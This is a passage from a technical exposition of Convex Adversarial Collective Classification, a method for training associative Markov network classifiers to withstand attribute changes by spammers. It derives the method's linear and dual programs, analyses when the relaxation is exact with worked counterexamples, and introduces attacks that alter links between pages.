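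The method also depends on the adversary attacking each example separately. Globerson and Roweis consider a variant where the adversary deletes the same K features from every example. That adversary is weaker, and the learner's problem is still convex, but the worst deletion is much harder to find. The adversary has to maximise a sum of hinge losses that all depend on the same deletions, so ranking the contributions no longer works. There are more than 10^22 ways to delete 10 of the 784 pixels in a digit image, which is too many to try.

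### Turning products into linear constraints

Links between pages also tie the adversary's choices together. Convex Adversarial Collective Classification (CACC), which Torkamani developed with Daniel Lowd, deals with this for associative Markov networks. As before, x is the original input, x̃ the changed one and ŷ the true labelling. For fixed weights, the adversary solves

$$\max_{\tilde x,\,y}\;\sum_{i,j,k} w_j^k\,\tilde x_{ij}\,(y_i^k-\hat y_i^k)+\sum_{(i,l)\in E,\;k} w_e^k\,(y_i^k y_l^k-\hat y_i^k\hat y_l^k)+\sum_{i,k}(1-\hat y_i^k)\,y_i^k$$

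where every x̃_ij and y_i^k is 0 or 1, each page has one label, and at most D attributes change. The last sum is another way to write the Hamming distance.

The true labels are known, so the terms with ŷ are already linear. Two kinds of product remain. The link product y_i^k y_l^k becomes the variable y_il^k, as in ordinary AMN training. The product x̃_ij y_i^k is new, because in ordinary training the attributes are fixed. Torkamani treats it in the same way and replaces it with an auxiliary variable z_ij^k:

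$$z_{ij}^k\ge 0,\qquad z_{ij}^k\le \tilde x_{ij},\qquad z_{ij}^k\le y_i^k$$

If page i lacks attribute j or does not have label k, one of the upper bounds is 0, so z is 0. If both factors are 1, z can be anything from 0 to 1. The objective multiplies z by the weight w_j^k. If that weight is positive, the maximisation raises z to 1, which is the correct product. If the weight is zero, z does not affect the objective.

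With a negative weight, the maximisation would lower z to 0 even when both factors are 1, and the adversary would escape a penalty that the real model imposes. A further constraint prevents this:

$$z_{ij}^k\ge \tilde x_{ij}+y_i^k-1$$

The lower bound on z forces it up to 1 when both factors are 1 and has no effect otherwise. CACC doesn't need this bound because Torkamani requires non-negative weights.

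Torkamani points out that z equals the product if at least one factor is a whole number. If x̃ is 1, for instance, the smaller of x̃ and y is y, which is also their product. z differs from the product only when both factors are fractional. If both are ½, z can be ½ while the product is ¼.

### The adversary's linear program

The number of changed attributes is linear in x̃, so the budget is a single linear constraint. The last step is to let x̃ and y take any value between 0 and 1. The adversary's problem is now a linear program:

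$$\max_{\tilde x,\,y,\,z}\;\sum_{i,j,k} w_j^k\,(z_{ij}^k-\hat y_i^k\,\tilde x_{ij})+\sum_{(i,l)\in E,\;k} w_e^k\,(y_{il}^k-\hat y_i^k\hat y_l^k)+\sum_{i,k}(1-\hat y_i^k)\,y_i^k$$

All its variables are non-negative, and the table lists its other constraints. The right-hand column shows each constraint's multiplier, which becomes a variable in the dual.

| Constraint | Purpose | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
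| z_ij^k ≤ x̃_ij | An attribute counts only if it is present | α_ij^k ≥ 0 |
| z_ij^k ≤ y_i^k | It counts towards label k only if the page has label k | β_ij^k ≥ 0 |
| y_il^k ≤ y_i^k | A link counts only if page i has label k | γ_il^k ≥ 0 |
| y_il^k ≤ y_l^k | The same for page l | γ_li^k ≥ 0 |
| Σ_k y_i^k = 1 | Each page has one label | η_i, any sign |
| x̃_ij ≤ 1 | An attribute is at most fully present | ρ_ij ≥ 0 |
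| Σ_ij (1 − 2x_ij) x̃_ij ≤ D − Σ_ij x_ij | At most D attributes change | μ ≥ 0 |

The last row is the budget constraint with the known quantities on the right. The factor 1 − 2x_ij is +1 for an attribute the page originally lacked, so adding the attribute uses budget. The factor is −1 for an attribute the page originally had, so keeping the attribute offsets the −x_ij on the right.

For given weights, this program finds the worst changes and the labelling they favour at the same time, which avoids the problem with alternating between them.

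### Taking the dual

Torkamani's 2013 report and his thesis both say that the dual replaces the maximisation, but neither writes out the dual. The standard derivation turns each constraint of the maximisation into a dual variable, called a multiplier, and each variable of the maximisation into a dual constraint. The dual constraint for a variable requires the sum of its coefficients in the original constraints, each times the corresponding multiplier, to be at least its coefficient in the objective.

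- The variable z_ij^k appears in the first two rows and has the coefficient w_j^k in the objective. Its constraint is α_ij^k + β_ij^k ≥ w_j^k.
- The link variable y_il^k gives γ_il^k + γ_li^k ≥ w_e^k.
- The label variable y_i^k gives η_i ≥ 1 − ŷ_i^k + Σ_j β_ij^k + Σ_l γ_il^k, where l runs over the pages linked to i.
- The attribute variable x̃_ij gives ρ_ij ≥ Σ_k (α_ij^k − w_j^k ŷ_i^k) − μ(1 − 2x_ij).

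The dual objective multiplies each right-hand side in the table by its multiplier and adds the constant from the primal objective:

$$\min\;\sum_i \eta_i+\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}+\mu\Big(D-\sum_{i,j}x_{ij}\Big)-\sum_{(i,l)\in E,\;k} w_e^k\,\hat y_i^k\hat y_l^k$$

To make this easier to read, let r_ij = ρ_ij − μx_ij. Then Σρ_ij − μΣx_ij becomes Σr_ij, and the budget contributes only μD.

The maximisation has a feasible solution (the original input with the true labelling), and its value is finite because every variable lies between 0 and 1. Strong duality therefore holds, and the two programs have the same optimal value. Replacing one with the other inside the structural SVM gives the complete CACC training problem:

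$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\mu,\,\alpha,\,\beta,\,\gamma,\,\eta,\,r}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\,\xi$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \xi\;\ge\;\mu D+\sum_i\eta_i+\sum_{i,j}r_{ij}-\sum_{(i,l)\in E,\;k} w_e^k\,\hat y_i^k\hat y_l^k$$

$$\eta_i\;\ge\;1-\hat y_i^k+\sum_j\beta_{ij}^k+\sum_{l:\,(i,l)\in E}\gamma_{il}^k\quad\text{for all } i,k$$

$$r_{ij}\;\ge\;\sum_k\big(\alpha_{ij}^k-w_j^k\,\hat y_i^k\big)-\mu\,(1-x_{ij}),\qquad r_{ij}\;\ge\;-\mu\,x_{ij}\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

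$$\alpha_{ij}^k+\beta_{ij}^k\ge w_j^k,\qquad \gamma_{il}^k+\gamma_{li}^k\ge w_e^k,\qquad w,\,\mu,\,\alpha,\,\beta,\,\gamma\ge 0$$

The data x and ŷ, the budget D and the constant C are known, so every constraint is linear in the unknowns, and the only quadratic term is the penalty on the weights. Standard solvers handle such programs in polynomial time. The value ξ must reach is the exact robust loss whenever the adversary's linear program has an integral optimum, which Torkamani proves for two labels. Otherwise, it is an upper bound on that loss.

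The robust loss is a convex function of the weights w even before duality is applied. Duality describes this function compactly, with a manageable number of linear constraints instead of one for every combination of labelling and changed input. Torkamani describes the nested program as non-convex and credits duality with making it convex. That is true if w, x̃, y and z are all treated as variables of one program, because the weights then multiply the other variables.

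The last term in the constraint on ξ is the link reward of the true labelling. Torkamani drops it from the adversary's linear program because it doesn't affect the adversary's choice. He also leaves it out of the learner's program, in both the 2013 report and the thesis, but there it matters because it depends on the link weights. Without it, a larger link weight could only raise the loss and the penalty, so the best link weights would all be zero and CACC would make no use of the links. The omission is probably a mistake in the write-up and not in the code, because his program for ordinary AMNs includes the term and, in his experiments, CACC behaves differently from the method without links.

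### What the dual variables do

An attribute's reward w_j^k depends on two decisions: whether the attribute is present and whether the page has label k. The multipliers split this reward into a part α assigned to the attribute and a part β assigned to the label. Similarly, the two γ multipliers split a link's reward between its two pages. Each part then depends on only one decision, so each page and each attribute can be considered separately.

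For page i, η_i is the value of its best label, counting 1 if that label is wrong, plus the page's shares of the rewards. For each attribute, r_ij is the better of two options, having the attribute in the changed input or not having it, with μ subtracted from whichever option requires a switch. An adversary with budget D can make at most D switches, so the subtractions total at most μD, and adding μD makes up for them.

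Any split gives an upper bound on the loss. The model adds the reward w_j^k to the score only when the attribute is present and the page has label k, and then the two parts together cover it. When only one of these conditions holds, the bound still includes part of the reward, though the model adds none of it. Minimising over the split and the multiplier makes this overcount as small as possible.

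The toy network from earlier illustrates this. Page A contains "casino" (3 for spam), B and C contain "contact" (1 for legitimate), A's links to B and C are worth 2 each, and all three pages are spam. Trying every change gave a robust loss of 5 for a budget of one. To prove this bound with the dual, we set the price at 1 and split each link's reward equally between its two ends. On page A, we assign 2 of the 3 points for "casino" to the attribute and 1 to the label. We assign all other attribute rewards to the attributes. This gives the following values.

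| Page | η (best label) | r for "casino" | r for "contact" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

For page A, spam is worth 3, with 1 from its share of "casino" and 2 from the two half-links. Legitimate is also worth 3, with 2 from the half-links and 1 for being wrong. Keeping "casino" on A is worth 2 − 3 = −1, because the true labelling gains 3 from the word. Deleting it subtracts the price of 1, so r is −1 either way. The table adds up to 8. Adding 1 for the budget and subtracting 4 for the true labelling's links gives 5, which matches the robust loss. With a budget of two, the same split gives 6, which is also exact.

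### How large the program is

The table gives the number of variables and constraints in the training program for N objects, M attributes, L labels and |E| links, excluding non-negativity constraints. The examples in brackets are for a graph the size of those in Torkamani's synthetic tests, with 100 objects, 30 attributes, two labels and 400 links.

| Part of the program | Variables | Constraints |
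| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute weights and their splits | ML + 2NML (12,060) | NML (6,000) |
| Link weights and their splits | L + 2\|E\|L (1,602) | \|E\|L (800) |
| Best label of each object | N (100) | NL (200) |
| Presence or absence of each attribute | NM (3,000) | 2NM (6,000) |
| Price and slack variable | 2 (2) | 1 (1) |

The program has 16,764 variables and 13,001 constraints in total. For a fixed number of attributes and labels, its size grows linearly with the numbers of objects and links. Torkamani solved his programs with the commercial solver CPLEX, most in under a minute on a single processor core.

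The product NML limits how large a problem the program can handle. With 1,000 pages, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and two labels, the attribute splits alone need 40 million variables. The program can't save space by storing only the words that each page contains, as text programs often can, because the adversary may add any missing word and the program has to account for each one. If the adversary could only delete words, as in Globerson and Roweis's model, the program could leave out the missing words.

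### Special cases

With a budget of zero, CACC is an ordinary AMN. The term μD vanishes, so μ can be as large as needed without increasing the learner's objective. When μ is large enough, the adversary gains nothing by switching any attribute, so every attribute keeps its original value and the program reduces to the one Taskar and colleagues derived.

If the link weights are fixed at zero instead, nothing connects the pages' labels, and the result is an adversarial SVM of the kind that Teo and colleagues trained, which Torkamani calls SVMInvar. However, Teo and colleagues limit the changes to each email separately, whereas D in CACC limits the total for the whole network. CACC matches their setting only if each page has its own limit. With a shared limit, every switch the adversary uses on one page leaves fewer for the others.

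With the budget and the link weights both set to zero, the problem becomes an ordinary SVM. When there are two labels, the loss for each page then depends only on the differences u_j between attribute j's weights for spam and for legitimate. Subtracting the smaller weight in each pair from both weights preserves their difference and reduces the penalty, so at the optimum one weight in each pair is zero. The penalty is then ½‖u‖², and the loss is the usual hinge loss for the weight vector u, summed over the pages.

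### Extensions

CACC can also handle the other limits on the adversary that Torkamani suggests. With separate budgets, each budget adds a linear constraint to the adversary's program and so has its own dual variable. The term μD becomes the sum of each budget times its dual variable, and each attribute uses the dual variable of the budget it belongs to.

Protecting objects or attributes, such as the legitimate pages, makes the program smaller, because a fixed attribute needs no z, α, β or r. Its weight goes directly into the constraint for the page's best label, and the true labelling's reward for it goes into the constraint on ξ. The model in the thesis gives every object an attribute equal to 1, which represents how common each label is. It makes sense to protect this attribute too, as Globerson and Roweis do with their bias feature, because it isn't part of the page and an adversary can't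 remove it.

The method also extends from pairs to larger associative groups, such as all the pages on one website. The model adds a reward if every member of the group has the same label k. In the adversary's program, one variable stands for the whole group and may not exceed any member's y_i^k. The dual splits the group's reward among all its members instead of between two, so the program grows with the total size of the groups rather than the number of ways to label them.

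## When does the relaxation give the exact worst case?

CACC's linear program lets the adversary make fractional changes, such as deleting half of a word. The program's optimal value, the relaxed loss, therefore equals the true robust loss only if some optimal solution is integral. Otherwise the relaxed loss is higher, and training may produce worse weights because it accounts for attacks that nobody can carry out.

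According to Theorem 1 of Torkamani's 2013 report, the adversary's program has an integral optimum whenever the weights are non-negative and there are two labels. Torkamani and Lowd accordingly claim, in the abstract of their conference paper, to find optimal weights in polynomial time against an adversary who can change up to a fixed number of attributes. Torkamani's 2016 thesis repeats the theorem and its proof without correction.

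For trained weights, the theorem holds if the adversary's objective includes a penalty for each change. It fails if the adversary instead has a hard budget, as in CACC. The counterexamples below, the rule for budgets and the hardness argument are not from the published papers, so their arithmetic appears in full.

### How the proof works

The idea of the proof is that attacking an AMN is a prediction problem in a larger AMN. With two labels, prediction in an AMN always has an integral optimum, so the attack should have one too.

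The budget is the first obstacle, because it is a single constraint on all the objects, and an AMN has no such constraint. Torkamani removes the budget with a Lagrange multiplier μ, a penalty subtracted from the adversary's objective for each changed attribute. For the right μ, the penalized program has the same optimal value as the budgeted one, once μD is added back.

Next, he assumes that each attribute has a positive weight for at most one label. If "casino" has weight 5 for spam and 2 for legitimate, he subtracts 2 from both. He then replaces the attribute variables x̃ with new variables v:

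$$v_{ij}^1=\begin{cases}\tilde x_{ij} & \text{if } w_j^1>0\\ 1-\tilde x_{ij} & \text{if } w_j^1=0\end{cases}\qquad v_{ij}^2=1-v_{ij}^1$$

In effect, this gives every page-word entry a label of its own. Let label 1 be spam. The entry for "casino" on a page then has the label spam if the page contains the word and legitimate if it doesn't. For "contact", a word that indicates legitimate pages, it is the other way round. The product in the score becomes

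$$w_j^k\,\tilde x_{ij}\,y_i^k=w_j^k\,v_{ij}^k\,y_i^k$$

The right side is a reward for the entry and its page having the same label, so it is an associative link. The penalty for each change and the score of the true labelling are linear in x̃, so they are also linear in v and act like attribute evidence for the entries. The result is an AMN whose objects are the pages and their entries. For 100 pages and 30 attributes, it has 3,100 objects.

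The last step is rounding. The random threshold that worked for ordinary AMN prediction works here too, but Torkamani adapts a different argument from Taskar and colleagues. It starts with an optimal solution that has some fractional values. The same small amount λ is subtracted from every fractional value for label 1 and added to every fractional value for label 2. The fractional values for each label move together, so their order stays the same, and each link variable is still the smaller of the two values it joins. The objective changes by λ times a constant, so either this shift or its reverse does not lower it. The shift continues in that direction until some value reaches 0 or 1. That value is then fixed, and the process repeats. Each round leaves fewer fractional values, so eventually none remain.

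This argument is sound for the priced problem. It also means that a minimum-cut algorithm can find the worst priced attack without a linear programming solver.

### An attribute with weight for both labels

The theorem requires only non-negative weights, so an attribute may have positive weight for both labels, and the theorem can then fail. Consider a single page with no links, whose true label is 1. It has one attribute, with weight 2 for both labels, and the adversary may make one change. The attribute adds 2 to the score of each label, so the labels tie whether or not the adversary deletes it, and the true robust loss is 1.

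In the relaxation, the adversary can delete half of the attribute and give the page half of each label, so that x̃ = y¹ = y² = ½. The auxiliary variables z¹ and z² can then be ½ as well, and the objective is

$$2(z^1+z^2)-2\tilde x+y^2=2\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right)-2\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1.5$$

The program counts the remaining half of the attribute twice, once for each label. Its optimum is 1.5, but no integral solution has a value above 1, so the theorem as stated is false for these weights. The short proof in the main text subtracts the smaller weight from both weights and assumes that the optimum stays the same. That holds for the original problem, but in the relaxation the subtraction lowers the optimum to 1.

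A lemma in the appendix of the 2013 report resolves this for training by showing that the smaller of an attribute's two weights, θ, is zero at the optimum. On each page, θ contributes θ(z¹ + z² − x̃) to the adversary's objective. Because y¹ + y² = 1, the sum min(x̃, y¹) + min(x̃, y²) is at least x̃, so this contribution is never negative. Reducing θ therefore never raises the relaxed loss, and it always lowers the penalty on the weights.

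The lemma doesn't cover weights from another source, such as a model being tested for robustness. For those weights, one remedy is to subtract the smaller weight from both before solving the adversary's program, which leaves all predictions unchanged. Another is to add the constraint z¹ + z² ≤ x̃, which rules out the double counting directly. Every real attack satisfies this constraint because a page has only one label.

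### A budget that falls between two attacks

The problem with the budget is more serious. The full proof in the appendix deals with an adversary who is penalised for each change but has no budget. It even allows a different penalty for each attribute of each page. Only the short proof connects this to the budget D. Torkamani writes there that minimising over the multiplier adjusts the penalty until at most D attributes change, but "does not affect the integrality of the inner maximization". At the right penalty there is an integral optimum, but it may need more than D changes or have a lower loss than the relaxation gives.

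Two linked pages are enough to show this. Both have true label 1, and each contains the model's only attribute. The attribute has weight a for label 1, the link has weight e for label 1, and all other weights are zero. The adversary may delete the attribute from one page. The table gives the bracketed term of the structured hinge loss for each number of wrong labels, assuming the adversary deletes from a wrongly labelled page if there is one. The numbers in brackets are the values for a = e = 1.

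| Wrong labels | No deletion | One deletion | Two deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 − e − a (−1) | 1 − e (0) | 1 − e (0) |
| 2 | 2 − e − 2a (−1) | 2 − e − a (0) | 2 − e (1) |

With one deletion, the largest value is 0, so the true robust loss is 0. If every variable in the relaxation is set to ½, each attribute is half deleted, which uses the whole budget of one deletion. The attribute term for each page is a(½ − ½) = 0. The link term is e(½ − 1) = −½, and the two half-wrong labels add 1, so the relaxed loss is at least 0 − ½ + 1 = 0.5.

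The relaxation fails here because no penalty per deletion makes one deletion the adversary's best choice. With a penalty of ½, the loss minus the total penalty is 0 for no deletions, 0 − ½ = −½ for one, and 1 − 1 = 0 for two, so deleting nothing and deleting both are equally good. With a higher penalty the adversary deletes nothing, and with a lower one it deletes both. The relaxation therefore uses an equal mix of these two choices. The rounding argument fails for the same reason. Rounding all the halves down to 0 raises the loss to 1 but deletes both attributes, which is over budget. Rounding them up to 1 deletes nothing and lowers the loss to 0.

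This difference changes the weights that training finds. Suppose the coefficient C on the slack is large enough that training drives the loss to zero (C ≥ 4 is enough here). For exact training, zero loss in the column for one deletion requires e ≥ 1 and a + e ≥ 2. The smallest weights that satisfy both are (a, e) = (1, 1), with a penalty of ½(1 + 1) = 1. The relaxed loss includes half of the two-deletion loss 2 − e, so it reaches zero only if e ≥ 2. The smallest weights are then (0, 2), with a penalty of ½ · 4 = 2.

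Relaxed training has doubled the penalty and stopped using the attribute. Exact training would give these weights against an adversary with a budget of two. The published guarantee of optimal weights therefore fails even for two pages and one attribute.

The relaxation can be inexact even without links. Suppose a single spam page contains two words, each with weight 2 for spam, and the adversary may delete one. The true label still wins by 2, so the true loss is 0. The relaxation also allows deleting half of each word and labelling the page half spam. This again gives a loss of 0.5, because the attribute terms cancel and half a wrong label remains. Globerson and Roweis's program gives the correct value of 0 for this page because it has a separate constraint for each of the two possible labels and so never mixes them. The same approach would work for any unlinked page with its own budget,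 but a linked network has far too many labellings to give each one a constraint.

### The rule for two labels

Let V(m) be the true robust loss when the adversary may make at most m changes. It never decreases as m grows. For a price μ, the adversary's best integral attack is worth the largest value of V(m) − μm. The priced relaxation has the same optimum, by the part of Torkamani's proof that holds, provided that each attribute has weight for only one label. Linear programming duality then gives the relaxed loss for a budget of D:

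$$R(D)=\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\max_{m}\;\big[V(m)+\mu\,(D-m)\big]$$

Geometrically, max_m [V(m) + μ(D − m)] is the height at D of the lowest line of slope μ that lies on or above all the points (m, V(m)). Minimising over μ finds the line that is lowest at D. As D varies, these minimum heights trace out the upper concave envelope of V, the shape of a string stretched tightly over the points.

The relaxation therefore gives the exact worst case at every budget where V equals its envelope, and an upper bound at all other budgets. The table compares the two-page network with the three-page toy network from earlier sections.

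| Changes allowed | Toy network: true loss | Toy network: relaxed loss | Two pages: true loss | Two pages: relaxed loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

In the toy network, the first change adds 3 to the loss and the second adds 1. Each change adds less than the one before it, so V is concave and the relaxation is exact for every budget. In the two-page network, the first deletion adds nothing to the loss without the second, so V lies below its envelope at one deletion.

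The envelope is also the exact worst case for an adversary who can randomise and has to respect the budget only on average. In the two-page network, this adversary could toss a coin to decide whether to delete both attributes or neither. This averages one deletion and gives an expected loss of ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5. CACC trains against this stronger adversary. An average limit may be more realistic for a spammer who sends out many pages and has a fixed amount of labour.

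At a budget of zero the two losses are always equal, because the envelope starts at V(0), so Taskar and colleagues' result for ordinary AMNs is unaffected. At larger budgets, the relaxation is often loose for the models that robust training is meant to produce. A good robust model has no loss for the first few changes and then fails when the adversary has removed enough evidence. V is therefore flat at first and then rises, so the envelope lies above it. If V is 0 up to ten changes and 30 at twenty, the relaxed loss at a budget of ten is at least 15.

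In particular, for any budget of at least one change, the relaxed loss is zero only if the model withstands every possible number of changes. Let T be the total number of page-attribute entries that the adversary could switch. Concavity gives

$$R(D)\;\ge\;\frac{D}{T}\,V(T)$$

So with a budget of a tenth of all entries, the training objective includes at least a tenth of the loss from a complete rewrite. This pushes the learner to shift weight from attributes to links, as in the move from (1, 1) to (0, 2).

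With separate budgets, V depends on all the budgets together, and the relaxed loss is still the concave envelope of V. Protecting certain attributes from change, by contrast, only fixes some of the variables, so it adds no new source of fractional values.

### How large the gap can be

Let m₁ and m₂ be the nearest budgets below and above D where V touches its envelope, and let G be the largest difference between an attribute's weights for the two labels. One switch changes the loss by at most G, so V(m₂) is at most V(D) + (m₂ − D)G. The envelope at D lies on the straight line between V(m₁) and V(m₂), and V(m₁) is no more than V(D). It follows that

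$$R(D)-V(D)\;\le\;\frac{(D-m_1)(m_2-D)}{m_2-m_1}\;G$$

For the two-page network, m₁ = 0, D = 1, m₂ = 2 and G = 1, so the bound is ½, which equals the gap. The relaxation is therefore most accurate when no single attribute has a large weight and the attacks on either side of the budget are similar in size. If a network has many small, separate clusters, an adversary can usually break them one at a time, so m₁ and m₂ tend to be close. They may be far apart in a densely linked network, which may withstand many changes and then fail all at once.

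Such networks can have very large gaps. Take ten pages, all linked to one another and all with true label 1. Each contains one attribute with weight 20 for label 1. Each link adds 1 to the score if both its pages have label 2, and nothing if both have label 1. Giving a page label 2 while it still has its attribute lowers the score by 20, which is more than the page can add through its links and its own error. With one deletion, the adversary can therefore make only one page wrong, for a loss of 1. With ten deletions, it can make all ten wrong, and all 45 links then add 1, for a loss of 10 + 45 = 55. The relaxation allows a tenth of that attack for a tenth of the deletions, so the relaxed loss for one deletion is 5.5 instead of 1.

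Extending this construction shows that computing the exact robust loss under a hard budget is NP-hard, even with two labels and non-negative weights. The extension uses an arbitrary network instead of a fully linked one, and an attribute weight large enough that the adversary never gains by mislabelling a page without deleting its attribute. The best attack with a budget of D is then to choose the D pages with the most links among them, and the loss is D plus the number of those links. Computing this loss would reveal whether the network contains D pages that all link to one another, which is the NP-complete clique problem. Unless P = NP, no linear program of polynomial size can be exact in every case, so a better proof cannot fix the theorem.

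### More than two labels

With three or more labels, a relaxation of an AMN can have a fractional optimal solution even without an adversary. Suppose three pages are each linked to the other two. The first page has evidence worth 3 for each of labels A and B, the second has the same for B and C, and the third for A and C. Each link adds 1 if its pages have the same label. If every page takes half of each label it has evidence for, the evidence adds up to 9 and each link adds ½, for a total of 10.5. The best whole labelling scores 10. If every page has a label it has evidence for, at most one pair can agree, which gives 9 + 1 = 10, while giving all three pages the same label scores 6 + 3 = 9.

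Taskar and colleagues prove that when links join pairs of objects, some whole labelling scores at least half of the relaxed optimum. For larger groups, the fraction is one divided by the size of the largest group. A rounding procedure shows why the bound holds for pairs. Each round picks a label k and a threshold between 0 and 1 at random, then gives label k to every unlabelled page whose value for k is at least the threshold. The rounds repeat until every page has a label. Each page ends up with label k with probability equal to its fractional value for k, so the expected evidence is unchanged. For a linked pair, the chance that both pages get label k in the same round, given that at least one of them gets a label, is at least half the smaller of their two values for k. The expected link reward is therefore at least half of the link reward in the relaxation.

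However, this guarantee applies to scores, while training depends on differences between scores. Suppose the true labelling scores 100 and the relaxed optimum of score plus distance is 110, so the relaxed loss is 10. A guarantee of one half only ensures that some whole labelling reaches 55. The true labelling already exceeds that, so the real loss could be anything from 0 to 10.

The adversary adds another difficulty. Substituting v for x̃ worked because an attribute's two states, present and absent, could be matched to a page's two possible labels. They can't be matched this way when a page has four possible labels. The lemma about shared weights is also weaker, because training still drives the smallest of an attribute's weights to zero, but two of the others can be positive. If the weights are 2, 2 and 0 and the page's true label has weight 2, half-deleting the attribute gives a relaxed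 loss of 1.5 when the true loss is 1, as before, even when changes are free. Requiring the z variables for an attribute to add up to at most x̃ removes this overcount for any number of labels. It also makes the dual slightly smaller, because the attribute then needs one multiplier α instead of one for each label.

Torkamani reports that his solutions were always integral on a set of Reuters news articles with four topics, although nothing guaranteed this. The result is encouraging, since linear relaxations of prediction problems are often exact in practice, even where theory allows fractions. But he doesn't say whether he checked the simulated attacks, the worst cases during training, or both. He also doesn't report checking his two datasets with two labels, where he believed the theorem guaranteed integral solutions. By the rule above, a hard budget can produce fractions there too.

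A loose relaxation can still be a reasonable basis for training. *Parameter Learning of Loopy MRFs with Structural SVMs* compares approximate ways of training structural SVMs on networks where exact prediction is intractable. The linear relaxation adds fractional outputs to the training problem, and a solver can handle this modified problem exactly. It appeared to train more reliable models than the other approaches. Loopy belief propagation, a common approximation that passes messages between neighbouring objects, was often worse than a simple greedy search at finding the worst output. These comparisons involved no adversary who changes the input, so they support relaxing the labels but provide little evidence about fractional changes to attributes.

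### What a user can do about fractions

The quickest check is to solve the adversary's linear program once more at the trained weights. If all values in the solution are whole numbers, the relaxed loss equals the model's true robust loss. If some are fractional, the two losses may differ, but this isn't certain because an integral solution may be just as good.

With two labels, rounding can narrow down the true loss. The user picks a threshold between 0 and 1 and gives label 1 to every page and every entry whose value for label 1 exceeds it. Different thresholds give different real attacks, each optimal for the number of changes it makes. The most damaging one within the budget gives a lower bound on the true loss, and the relaxed loss is an upper bound. In the two-page network with weights (1, 1), the thresholds give one attack with no deletions and one with two, so the true loss for one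 deletion lies between 0 and 0.5. A user can often raise the lower bound by using the rest of the budget on the most damaging remaining changes.

This check covers only the loss of the trained model, so its weights may still not be the best available. At the weights (0, 2), the two-page network has a true loss of 0 and a relaxed loss of 0, yet exact training gives (1, 1). The relaxation overstated the loss at (1, 1), which steered training away from those better weights. A stronger test is whether the optimal solution of the adversary's program is integral and unique. If it is, it remains optimal for all weights close to the trained ones, so the relaxed and true objectives agree there. The trained weights are then a local minimum of the true objective and, since that objective is convex, a global one. Training often ends at weights where several attacks tie, and the test doesn't apply there.

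Alternatively, the user can replace the budget with a fixed penalty per change by setting μ to that penalty in the CACC program and dropping the term μD. With two labels, the program is then exact, and the theorem and its appendix apply unchanged. But the resulting model is optimal for a different adversary. With a large penalty on slack and a penalty of ½ per change, training on the two-page network gives the weights (½, 1). One deletion then causes a loss of ½, and two cause a loss of 1. No penalty per change gives the weights (1, 1), which protect completely against one deletion.

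Prices also give a more favourable reading of models that CACC has already trained. The solver chooses a value of μ along with the weights, and those weights are exactly optimal against an adversary who pays that price. They come with a guarantee for attacks of every size:

$$V(m)\;\le\;R(D)+\mu\,(m-D)\quad\text{for every } m$$

For example, if the relaxed loss is 12 at a budget of 20 and μ is 0.4, an attack with 30 changes can cause a loss of at most 12 + 0.4 · 10 = 16. The user can therefore treat the budget in CACC as a way to select μ, and can read the resulting guarantee from the solution.

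When the budget is a hard limit and the exact loss matters, the user can require whole numbers and solve an integer program. Only the page labels need this restriction. Once the labels are whole numbers, the objective is linear in the attributes, so the best attack is to rank the possible changes by damage and make the top D. With two labels, a network of 100 pages and 30 attributes needs 100 binary variables instead of 3,100. CPLEX, the solver that Torkamani used, also handles such mixed-integer problems. Because the problem is NP-hard, the running time can grow exponentially with the number of pages.

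Testing a finished model requires solving the integer program once for each budget of interest. Exact training requires solving it many times, because an integer program has no dual that could be added to the learner's program. The learner instead has to find the worst attack for its current weights, add it as a constraint, and train again, repeating until no attack violates the margin by more than the slack allows.

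## What if the adversary can change the links between objects?

CACC lets the adversary change the words on a page but not the links between pages. In the toy network, links are just as easy to exploit. Deleting the link between A and B leaves B with only the word "contact" as evidence, so the model labels B as legitimate. Deleting the link between A and C does the same to C. An adversary can also add links. A link from B to a page with strong evidence for "legitimate" would be enough to flip B's label.

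Such attacks work on real graphs. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, attacked a collective classifier of a kind that companies have used to detect malware and fake accounts. The classifier gives each node a reputation score and spreads the scores along the links. The attacker controls some malicious nodes and looks for the link changes that hide them with the least effort. In many cases, the share of the attacker's nodes that the classifier missed rose from 0 to above 90%. The attack still worked when the attacker didn't know the classifier's parameters or training data, or saw only 20% of the graph.

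### Why a link is harder to model than a word

Torkamani's proof for attributes depends on each word being evidence for only one label. A link is instead evidence that two pages share a label, since it raises the score whether both are spam or both are legitimate. Torkamani concluded in 2013 that link variables make the model non-associative. He left link changes to future work and expected the problem to be "almost certainly" non-convex.

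The algebra is also harder. Let e_il be 1 if the adversary keeps the link between pages i and l, and 0 if the adversary deletes it. The link's reward then contains e_il y_i^k y_l^k, a product of three unknowns, whereas an attribute's reward contains a product of only two.

### The attacker's problem

Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, took up the problem that Torkamani had left open. Their first attacker can delete up to D⁻ links and leaves the attributes x alone. For fixed weights, it solves

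$$\max_{y,\,e}\;\sum_{i,j,k} w_j^k x_{ij}(y_i^k-\hat y_i^k)+\sum_{(i,l)\in E,\;k} w_e^k\,e_{il}\,(y_i^k y_l^k-\hat y_i^k\hat y_l^k)+\sum_{i,k}(1-\hat y_i^k)\,y_i^k$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{(i,l)\in E}(1-e_{il})\le D^-,\quad \sum_k y_i^k=1,\quad e_{il},\,y_i^k\in\{0,1\}$$

Deleting a link removes its reward from both the true labelling and the alternative. The attacker therefore gains by deleting links that reward the true labelling but not the alternative.

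A stronger attacker can also add up to D⁺ links. Each candidate pair gets a variable that is 1 if the attacker links it. Zhou and Vorobeychik allow new links only between objects with different true labels, because they expect links within a class to help the classifier. This only halves the number of candidate pairs. Their Reuters graph has 431 articles in each of two classes, which leaves about 186,000 pairs, compared with 1,860 existing links.

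The restriction can also exclude useful attacks if the two labels have different link weights. Suppose a link adds 1 to the score when both pages are labelled spam and 5 when both are labelled legitimate. Linking two spam pages then adds 1 to the score of the true labelling and 5 to the score of a labelling that marks both as legitimate. If the two weights are equal, a new link between pages with the same true label never helps the attacker.

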